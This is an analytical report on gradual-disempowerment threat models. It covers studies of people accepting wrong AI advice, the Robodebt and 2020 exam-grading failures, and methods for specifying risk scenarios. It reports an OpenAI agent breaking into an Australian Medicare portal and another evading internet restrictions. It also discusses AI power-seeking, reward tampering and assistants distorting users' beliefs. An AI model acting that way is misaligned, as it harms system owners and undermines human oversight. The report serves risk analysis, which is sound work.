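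The same exercise exposes a different assumption in each account. Kulveit and colleagues assume that what harms most people also harms the few who could stop it. Davidson assumes that those few would get honest advice and act on it for everyone's benefit. If the few stay powerful while everyone else loses influence, his objection corrects the ending of Kulveit and colleagues' account but gives most people little reassurance.

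### Rejecting bad advice

Even a leader with a good adviser has to recognise when the advice is wrong. Experiments give some idea of how well ordinary people do this.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. Participants accepted the assistant's correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. They were also more confident than people who worked without the assistant.

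One of the experiments tested a remedy by giving half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and an immediate message telling them whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Participants got the bonus and the message together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. If it was the message, people dealing with slow harms would lack that help, because nobody tells them right away whether they were right.

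*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to override an AI, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives figures that appear to come from the same research, which used a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Payment raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8% and accuracy from 9% to 16%. Without AI, willingness to admit ignorance was 44% and accuracy was 27%.

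A high number of overrides doesn't prove that people are correcting anything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. Those overrides were mostly mistakes:

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants followed it | 54.2% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| Participants overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |
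| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Participants could tell good AI advice from bad to some extent, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But they chose correctly whether to follow the AI in only 63.9% of trials, and would have reached 75% by always following it. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it but didn't make them better at spotting errors. A bank that counted its loan officers' overrides as a safeguard could therefore be counting rejections of correct advice.

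Other results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing cases in which a court may rule for one side because the other hasn't responded. The reviewers checked each legal requirement separately with help from an AI system. They caught most of the system's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones they accepted.

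How work is divided between people and an AI may affect whether people catch its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its answer adopted it more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer showed less sign of relying on the model too much. This gives deployers a reason to have some staff judge cases before seeing the system's recommendation.

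Asking several AI systems may not be enough to catch a mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, found that teams were often too cautious about taking correct AI advice. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one abandoned it more than 10% of the time. A president whose five AI advisers all made the same mistake might likewise take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

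All these experiments use questions with known answers and participants who have little at stake. A minister has staff, rivals and months to think, but may also have publicly promised that the system works, and often nobody will know the right answer. So the experiments are good evidence that letting a human override the system is a weak safeguard by itself, but poor evidence about what a government would do over ten years.

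### When people like the harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the problem outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

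A language model rated each conversation for whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

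Users' own ratings are better evidence of whether people notice. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs without seeing the harm, sometimes acting on those beliefs by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Ratings were well below average when users felt the harm themselves because they regretted sending a message the AI had written.

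Sharma and colleagues also tested a possible safeguard, a model that companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of harm on 360 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Across more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who leaves ratings could explain some of the rise.

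The study covers single conversations with one company's assistant, so it can't show whether users changed their minds later. Taking bad advice about a partner also isn't the same as losing influence over the state. But the study is some evidence against Davidson's expectation that customers will choose products that are good for them, at least when they judge by how a conversation felt.

### Three months to reach the prime minister

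Australia's Medicare incident shows how long correction can take even when there is a definite event to correct. On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

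| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
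| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies have heard | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

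For more than half of the 92 days, nobody with authority knew about the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it only because a more conspicuous incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, had led the company to review old training incidents. Australia depended on the company responsible for the breach to discover it and warn the country, and claimants or borrowers would often depend on a deployer in the same way.

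The incident also supports Davidson's view that people learn. OpenAI promised to notify victims at once, even with partial information, and began monitoring models in training for unauthorised internet use. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that by 10 November, Australia was planning an AI safety regulator in response to the breach.

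### Companies that stopped

AI companies also interrupted their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

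In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI then held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports.

These decisions are the best recent evidence for Davidson's side. Identifiable people learned of a danger and gave up something valuable, despite strong competition. But the September incident came less than a month after OpenAI had resumed its largest run, so the first correction wasn't enough. And the companies mostly stopped training and testing, which few outsiders depended on. It would be much harder to withdraw a system that a benefits agency has used for five years, after the staff who knew the old procedure have left.

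### What would settle it

A break-in has a date and a victim who wants it to stop, and once it is found, hardly anyone argues that it should continue. A slow harm may have none of these features, and the deployer's own figures may improve while it happens. So a company that reacts quickly to a break-in may still be slow to question a profitable product. OpenAI's clumsy emails to Canberra also don't prove that a government with ten years to act would fail. Cases that lasted for years, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme of automated welfare debts, are better evidence for either conclusion.

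A more direct test would measure how long deployers take to correct a harm after someone has shown it to them:

delay = date of effective correction − date when the evidence reached someone who could act

Suppose researchers follow 40 benefits agencies that use AI to decide claims. Every year, independent auditors recheck a random sample of each agency's decisions and tell the head of the agency how many were wrong. Half of the agencies, chosen at random, keep enough trained staff to decide a tenth of all claims by hand. The others let the AI decide every claim.

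If *Gradual Disempowerment* is right about dependence, delays before correction should grow over the years, and grow faster in agencies that have lost their skilled staff. Davidson's argument suggests that delays should stay short or shrink, because the evidence becomes clearer and the reasons to act stronger. Jedlička would expect large differences between countries, with faster correction where claimants have organised.

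Even a clear result wouldn't show what happens to presidents and company heads. That would require observing a leader who knows about a serious harm and orders a stop. If the order works, Davidson is right about that leader. If the order is sincere but the institution can no longer carry it out, his objection fails. If a leader knows about the harm and never orders a stop, the problem is concentrated power, which Davidson also predicted.

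## How much detail helps, and when it misleads

Davidson found the gradual story more convincing after he added detail. The detail gives critics more claims to check, but it also makes the story less likely to come true, because people could lose their influence in many other ways.

### The price of another step

For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

This is the conjunction rule. Whenever both events happen, *A* happens, so adding *B* to a story can never make it more probable. For a story with several steps, the probability of the whole is

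P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

If a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten steps at 90% each, the probability is about 0.35. A story can therefore consist entirely of likely steps and still probably be false.

The calculation works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a writer instead judges five steps separately and gives each an 80% chance. The chance of the whole story could then be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the steps all happen together or not at all, as they might if they depend on one decision, such as a government's choice to automate its benefits system. If each step fails in a different fifth of the possible futures, one step always fails and the chance is 0.

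Separate pathways to the same harm raise the total. If ten independent pathways each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The total would be 50% if no two pathways could happen together, and 5% if they always did. So a shared cause makes it more likely that every step in a chain happens, but less likely that at least one of several pathways does. Kulveit argues that the economy, culture and the state all weaken for the same reason, which would affect a risk estimate in both ways.

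A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one story and gets 1% has estimated only the chance of that story, and the harm could be much more likely because it could also happen in other ways.

### What a plausible cause does to an estimate

People often judge a longer story to be more likely than a part of it. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year, and its estimates were higher on average.

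| Outcome | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in American oil consumption | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters' geometric mean estimate was more than three times as high with the invasion added. A geometric mean limits the influence of a few very high answers. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first judgement raises the second.

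Different people answered the two versions, so another explanation is possible. Mentioning Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger the first group had overlooked, in which case the estimate for the shorter story was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

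They also found that a motive makes a story more convincing. Students read about a man under police investigation and ranked several possible conclusions by likelihood. When the list included the claim that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked that as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the claim was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive rules out killings from revenge or in self-defence, so it can only make the claim less probable. Readers may likewise overrate threat models with an attacker, partly because a thief has an obvious motive, unlike a drifting institution.

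A scenario also makes it easier to imagine a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps than a careful plan failing in one of many individually unlikely ways. Gradual failure can happen in many such ways, so a writer who describes only one may lead readers to underestimate the overall probability of gradual failure.

The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the Istanbul result to futurists, who might write detailed histories of the future that sound much more plausible than they are. The mistake is easy to correct when the detailed and shorter versions are side by side, but a reader of a long scenario rarely sees the shorter one. A simple precaution is to estimate the outcome's probability before and after reading the story, and try to explain any difference.

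### Too loose to use

In 2022, a group of alignment researchers reviewed published threat models to find research projects worth doing. One of their complaints was that loosely defined capabilities make it hard to reason concretely. Their review includes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People will probably build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand how power over people would affect what they can do.
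2. Some of these systems will have flawed objectives.
3. Power helps with almost any objective, so these systems will seek it.
4. People will try to prevent this but fail, and will permanently lose power.

Carlsmith defines a system with "advanced capabilities" as one that outperforms the best humans on some set of important tasks, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Systems that fit this definition could be dangerous in very different ways. One that is unusually good at persuasion might win over the officials who supervise it, while one that is unusually good at engineering might build machines they can't switch off. Specifying the task would make the threat model narrower and less probable, but researchers would know what to test.

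Carlsmith divides his full argument into six claims and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. If each claim had a probability of 61%, the result would be about 5% (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Raising each probability by nine points, to 70%, would more than double the result, to about 12%.

The reviewers also worried that long chains of premises may push estimates too low. Someone might hedge a little on every claim without noticing how much this lowers the combined probability, or forget that later claims become more likely once earlier ones are true. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false. For this last reason, Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a couple of percentage points.

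This is the opposite of the mistake in Istanbul. People can overestimate the likelihood of a vivid story when they read it as a whole, and underestimate it when they judge its steps one at a time. Together, these biases are a good reason to distrust an estimate made in only one way, but neither is a reason to prefer a vague account.

Generality has advantages. Michael Cohen, whose paper was in the review, had argued that an advanced AI trained by reward would interfere with the reward itself. For example, a system rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature might tamper with the thermometer. The reviewers thought his argument made it harder to choose research projects because it didn't assume how people would build such a system. Cohen considered this a strength, because nobody knows what future methods will look like. An argument that covers many methods will probably stay relevant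 longer, but a researcher has to choose one method to run an experiment.

### What anyone does with a concrete story

In a public question session, someone asked Christiano why so few people had described concretely how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He guessed that writers avoid concrete stories partly because such stories take a long time to write and are almost certainly wrong. A reader with the right background may quickly find an obvious mistake, which is demoralising, especially if others then treat the mistake as a reason to reject the writer's general view.

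He also said it isn't clear what anyone does with a finished story. The questioner replied that people choose research based on their threat models, so someone worried about systems nobody can understand will work on different problems from someone worried about an AI with a subtly wrong goal. Christiano answered that most researchers already have expectations about such questions, including how explicitly a system will represent its preferences. His doubts were mainly about turning these expectations into one complete story. Such a story can show how a set of guesses fits together, but a researcher may need to settle only one of them.

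This is a good reason not to demand a full story from everyone who warns of gradual failure. A regulator deciding whether to require independent audits needs to know whether an agency would notice its own errors, but may not need to know who supplies the agency's software or who wins the next election. A writer can justify leaving out such details only if they still explain whether the agency would notice its errors.

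### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, deliberately includes many concrete predictions that could turn out to be false. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

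With so many details, the scenario was almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The grade is still informative because each prediction counts separately, and predicting an event too early is a smaller error than predicting one that never happens. But the authors graded their own work, and the speed of AI progress in 2025 is weak evidence about how people will respond to more dangerous systems later.

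One prediction was hard to grade because nobody had a good measurement of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, the prediction's starting point. The original estimate was made before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project now thinks that estimate was too high, and that the speed-up reached roughly the assumed level only in late 2025. The group suggests the grade may therefore be too harsh, since AI's contribution did grow during the year.

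Other people can grade a forecast too. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of the essay's major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to defend a favourite forecast by changing the standard later.

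Christiano and Critch give structural accounts without dates, and Critch thinks the order of events hardly matters, so grading their accounts against a calendar of events would test something they don't claim. A grader could instead test whether companies that automate less tend to fall behind, as they do in all of Critch's versions.

Suppose a supporter lists 20 industries and predicts that in at least 15 of them, the companies that have automated the most management will gain market share by 2030. Gains in only ten would be no better than chance. The supporter wouldn't have to predict which company wins or whether managers lose their jobs before engineers. But even gains in 18 industries would support only the first part of the story, since regulators might still keep control of highly automated companies.

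Kulveit and colleagues would have to choose their measure carefully. In their simplified model, wages rise before they collapse, so either a rise or a fall could fit the model unless they predict when wages will turn. The number of staff who can still do the work without AI might be easier to grade, because their argument implies it should start falling early. They would need to count those staff now to avoid the problem with the starting point.

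No one can grade the claim that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that they never will. A grader can, however, check whether a particular way to recover still exists, for instance by asking an agency to work without its AI system for a week.

### Symbols and decisions

An account can look precise without being concrete. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the risk from a misaligned autonomous system as

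ρ = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

The symbols stand for capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment and weakness of safeguards. A separate formula covers people's ability to intervene. The paper states that it has no calibrated scales and does not specify the function *f*, so the equation is a list of things to investigate, and nobody can calculate a risk from it.

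A better test of concreteness is whether someone could change a variable by making an identifiable decision. The examples in the last column, which are not from the paper, apply this test to a benefits agency.

| Variable | Who could change it, and how |
|---|---|
| External access | The agency can refuse to connect the system to its payment software |
| Autonomy | The agency can require a member of staff to approve each debt |
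| Authority to intervene | The head of the agency can give a named official the power to stop the system |
| Independent fallback capacity | The agency can keep enough trained staff to decide claims by hand |
| Dependence on the system | No single decision sets it, because it grows as staff leave and other offices begin to use the results |
| Strategic competence | The developer can influence it through training, but the agency can only choose another system |
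| Weakness of safeguards | Nobody can change it as a whole, because it combines evaluation, monitoring, governance and several other things |
| Human agency, from 0 to 1 | Nobody can act on it until the analyst specifies whose influence and which decisions it covers |

Sienicki and Sienicki recognise the last problem, saying that their number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions remain contestable. A country where claimants can challenge their debts but voters can't change the law might get the same score as one where the reverse is true, even though the two would need different remedies.

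Notation can still prevent mistakes. If *E* is a permanent existential loss and *C* is now a civilisation-scale catastrophe, the total risk is

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C)

The final term includes gradual disempowerment without any disaster, so an analyst who considers only disasters implicitly sets it to zero. The equation shows this omission but doesn't give the term's size.

The same paper also proposes measurable quantities, such as the chance of timely detection given a specified dangerous behaviour, and the chance of successful intervention given timely detection. For the benefits agency, auditors could insert 50 false debts into a test run that sends no real notices. If staff found 30 before the deadline and cancelled 24 of those, the two estimates would be 60% and 80%. Multiplying them gives 48%, the share of false debts that the agency corrected in time, so the conjunction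 rule here applies to results that the agency can try to improve.

### Which details to add

A detail is worth adding if it changes what someone would do or look for. In the example of the benefits agency that judges its system by the amount of debt it raises, a writer might add that the agency dismisses the staff who used to check the debts. The agency could then decide to keep some of them, and an auditor could count how many remain. The writer might also add that the minister wants good headlines. This makes the story more convincing, but it doesn't change the remedy or the audit unless it leads to a proposal, such as giving someone independent of the minister the power to suspend the system.

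Suppose each addition has a 70% chance of being true, given the rest of the account. Adding either one then reduces the account's probability by 30%. The detail about staff may still be worth including, because it gives the agency a way to prevent the harm. The minister's motive reduces the probability by the same amount and may only make readers more confident.

If two possibilities call for the same action, the writer can include both. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agency dismisses the staff and a 20% chance that it moves them to other work, where they lose their skill. An account that includes only the dismissals keeps 50% of its original probability, while one that includes both possibilities keeps 70%. The agency can respond to either by having some staff continue to check debts.

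## A minimal specification, tried on documented cases

Six fields seem to be enough to describe harm that comes from a system making decisions about people, if the account keeps only the details that change what someone would do. The set is this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted or tested it.

| Field | What the writer states |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Which organisation uses the system, who can withdraw it, and who gains from keeping it |
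| Decision domain | Which decisions the system makes or influences, how many, and whom they affect |
| Loss | What those people lose, and whether anyone can give it back |
| Corrections | For each correction that should work: who notices the harm, by what signal, with what authority to stop it, and by when |
| Reason for failure | For each correction: no signal, signal ignored, no authority, too costly, or too late |
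| Counter-evidence | One observation that would count against the account |

Most of this has precedents. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to include the points where barriers succeed or fail, users of STPA trace what information reaches each controller, and Stix and colleagues begin with the setting in which a deployer uses a system. The table leaves out probability and the attacker. An analyst can add probability later, but for harm that involves an attacker, NIST's longer list of fields is a better choice.

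The fields are easiest to test on a failure that investigators have already examined in detail.

### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated it for almost a year. The case can test the fields about correction, but because the scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, it cannot show whether AI makes such failures more likely.

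The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the calculation:

1. Take a person's yearly earnings from the tax office's records.
2. Divide them by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. Compare the result with what the person reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to show that they did not under-report.
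5. If they can't, demand repayment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman has no work for the first half of the year and claims benefits. In the second half she stops claiming and earns A$1,000 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. Her earnings for the year are A$13,000, and the average is

A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

The system compares this with the zero she reported in each of the first 13 fortnights, and treats the A$6,500 difference as unreported income. She then owes the benefits she would have lost if she had earned A$500 in each of those fortnights. To escape the debt, she has to prove what she earned in each fortnight. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left long before.

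Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. According to a summary of the inquiry's report published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials had seldom used it before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Under the new scheme, they applied it to people who didn't reply. About 60% of the 2,600 people in a 2015 pilot didn't reply.

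### Filling in the fields

The deployer was the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits and collected debts. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the law on entitlement to benefits. A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 as part of one of 51 budget proposals for social services. The Minister for Human Services had the authority to stop the scheme, and one holder of that office eventually did.

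The government expected to gain about A$1.7 billion from the scheme, but Eureka Street's *Robodebt* reports that it lost A$565.2 million. DHS had overestimated both the number and the size of the debts, and had to hire many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly. The deployer kept the system even though it was losing money. By then ministers had something else to gain from keeping it, since they had defended it in public and stopping would have meant admitting a mistake.

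The decision domain was whether a current or former recipient had under-reported their earnings in a given fortnight and, if so, how much they owed. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimates that DHS raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Eureka Street says the scheme demanded money from 526,000 people, so the sources evidently count differently.

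The loss included A$746 million that the government wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people and later refunded, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*. That is an average of just under A$2,000 each. Some of the loss was permanent. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them, and it was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

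For the last field, a critic in early 2015 could have proposed that officials calculate a sample of debts by hand. If the results nearly always matched the averaged figures, the warning about false debts was wrong. DHS had already made this comparison in 2014, and just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the ones its staff calculated by hand. The percentage doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was a good reason to find out before the cabinet committee met.

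### Five years of failed corrections

At least nine chances to stop the scheme passed before one succeeded. The table follows the official summary.

| Date | Who noticed, and how | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | DSS lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law | DHS took the references to averaging out of the proposal, and the final version assured the cabinet committee that overpayments would be calculated as before |
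| November 2015 | DHS staff drafted a brief on the results of the pilot | A general manager told them it would not go to the head of the department |
| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers and then the head of DHS | The head of DHS did not engage with her concerns |
| January–April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | DSS withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation, and the Ombudsman reported that the scheme followed the law |
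| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt and was unlawful | DHS didn't appeal, and carried on |
| February–June 2017 | Consultants from PwC wrote a report on the scheme's deficiencies | DHS never took delivery of it |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS critical draft advice on averaging | DSS paid the bill and left the advice in draft |
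| February and June 2019 | Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court | The government tried to prevent a ruling on averaging |
| March 2019 | The Ombudsman's office drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report | The head of DHS told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging did not comply with the law | The minister ordered DHS to stop on 8 November |

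The tribunal's ruling of 8 March 2017 is the clearest case of an ignored signal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official who ran DHS's internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read it. In early 2018, a new head of DHS received another critical ruling, by the law professor Terry Carney, and asked her chief lawyer, "Did we make an error?" The lawyer said they hadn't, because the department had relied on the information it had at the time.

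Taylor's warning also failed because a compliance officer could see what was wrong with individual cases but lacked the authority to change how the system handled them.

The five reasons for failure don't cover everything in the table. The Ombudsman had the authority to investigate and asked the right question, but officials kept the answer from him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that a deputy secretary of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that a general manager at DHS had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015. It found that the other four people it investigated, including a former minister and a former head of DHS, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

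"Signal blocked" therefore belongs on the list as a sixth reason. It needs a different remedy from "no signal", because another survey or warning light is little use if an official can stop the result from reaching anyone. The Royal Commission recommended legally requiring departments to assist the Ombudsman and strengthening the Ombudsman's power to obtain information.

Nobody set out to attack benefit recipients, but once DSS objected to averaging, DHS changed the wording of its proposal and kept the method. Security engineers would recognise this behaviour, since the thief in the online shop adapts to a safeguard in much the same way.

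Replacing the people involved didn't stop the scheme either. DHS changed its minister twice and its head once between the public outcry of January 2017 and the order to stop. Critch would expect this of a process that continues regardless of who takes part. But the newcomers got much of their information from the same officials, which is a simpler explanation and suggests an easier remedy.

### When the clock starts

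The length of the delay before Robodebt's correction depends heavily on who counts as someone who could act.

| Starting point | Time until the order to stop |
|---|---|
| DSS lawyers give their advice, November 2014 | About five years |
| The tribunal rules, 8 March 2017 | 975 days |
| The head of DHS receives the government solicitor's draft advice, 27 March 2019 | 226 days |
| DHS receives the Solicitor-General's opinion, 24 September 2019 | 45 days |
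| The minister hears of that opinion, 29 October 2019 | 10 days |

Someone who shares Davidson's confidence in leaders could point to the last row, where a minister took ten days to act on clear advice from the government's own lawyer. However, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary, he had learned of the earlier draft advice and its effect on 4 July, which makes the delay 127 days. The earlier rows also show how long an institution can keep clear advice from reaching a minister, or avoid asking for it. The claim that leaders would act once they knew doesn't account for most of the five years.

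### Deleting one field at a time

A field is worth keeping if somebody would lose the ability to make a choice without it. Robodebt provides an example for each.

If the account left out the deployer, it would say that "the Australian government" raised unlawful debts. But DSS had the legal advice and DHS ran the scheme. According to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, there is no evidence that DSS passed the advice to DHS when the advice arrived in November 2014, although DSS raised its objections the following January. The inquiry recommended requiring the departments to share legal advice, but a reformer who didn't know two departments were involved would have no reason to propose this. A researcher also couldn't test whether agencies with savings targets take longer to correct their mistakes.

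Without the decision domain, the account would be about automated welfare in general, and an auditor couldn't decide which cases to sample. Averaging mainly harmed people whose income varied, so an audit of recipients with steady part-time jobs might have found almost nothing wrong.

The kind of loss affects what a government should do while it is still unsure. If recipients could lose only money, it might be reasonable to keep collecting disputed debts and refund the mistakes with interest. But a refund can't undo a death or years of distress, which is a good reason to suspend collection as soon as someone disputes a debt. The Royal Commission recommended this, subject to any legal authority to do otherwise.

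Without a list of corrections, a government that can afford only one reform has no basis for choosing between more investigators for the Ombudsman, a system for publishing tribunal rulings and a better way for frontline staff to report problems.

The specification needs a separate field for why a correction failed, because similar corrections may fail for different reasons and need different repairs. Legal advice failed to stop the scheme in 2014 partly because it didn't appear in the proposal that went to cabinet. The inquiry's remedy was to attach such advice to budget proposals. That rule wouldn't have helped in 2018, when the advice stayed in draft, so the inquiry also proposed giving departments three months to finalise draft advice or record why they had decided not to.

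If a threat model doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it, an agency with an accurate system can never show that the threat is absent, and a regulator doesn't know when to stop inspecting. Researchers can also count almost any outcome as support for the threat model.

Other details make the story more vivid but fail this test. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for social services in early 2015, presented himself as a "welfare cop". Deleting that phrase changes none of the choices above, as long as the account still includes the fact that the government wanted savings.

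The investigators could fill in the fields so thoroughly because they had the power to demand evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) says the government handed over more than 958,000 documents and the inquiry heard 115 witnesses. A critic writing in 2015 could have named the deployer, the decisions, the likely loss and the check on a sample of debts. The critic could also have listed the tribunal and the Ombudsman as corrections, but would have had to guess why those corrections would fail.

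Such guesses can still be useful. For example, a journalist could have tested the prediction that "rulings against the scheme will not reach anyone who can change it" by asking DHS who read the rulings.

### A grading algorithm withdrawn in four days

England's 2020 exam results are a comparable case in which a correction worked. Pupils couldn't sit their exams because of Covid, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in every subject. For most classes, an algorithm then worked out a spread of grades, based largely on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, and assigned the grades in order of rank. Like Robodebt, the algorithm was a statistical procedure with rules that people had designed and could read.

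A good pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than any teacher expected. The algorithm's A-level results, which decide university places, came out on 13 August. Almost 40% were lower than the schools' predictions. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give each pupil the school's predicted grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

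| Field | Robodebt in early 2017 | Grading in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could withdraw it | The government | The government and Ofqual |
| Who gained from keeping it | A government that had promised savings | A government that wanted grades in line with earlier years |
| Signal | Complaints, press reports and a tribunal ruling | Protests, press reports and the gap between two sets of grades |
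| Deadline | None that officials had to meet | University places, which were filling up within days |
| Cost of stopping | The expected savings, and possibly refunds | Higher grades than in other years, and too many students for some courses |
| What could replace it | Slow checks of each person's income | Predictions that schools had already submitted |

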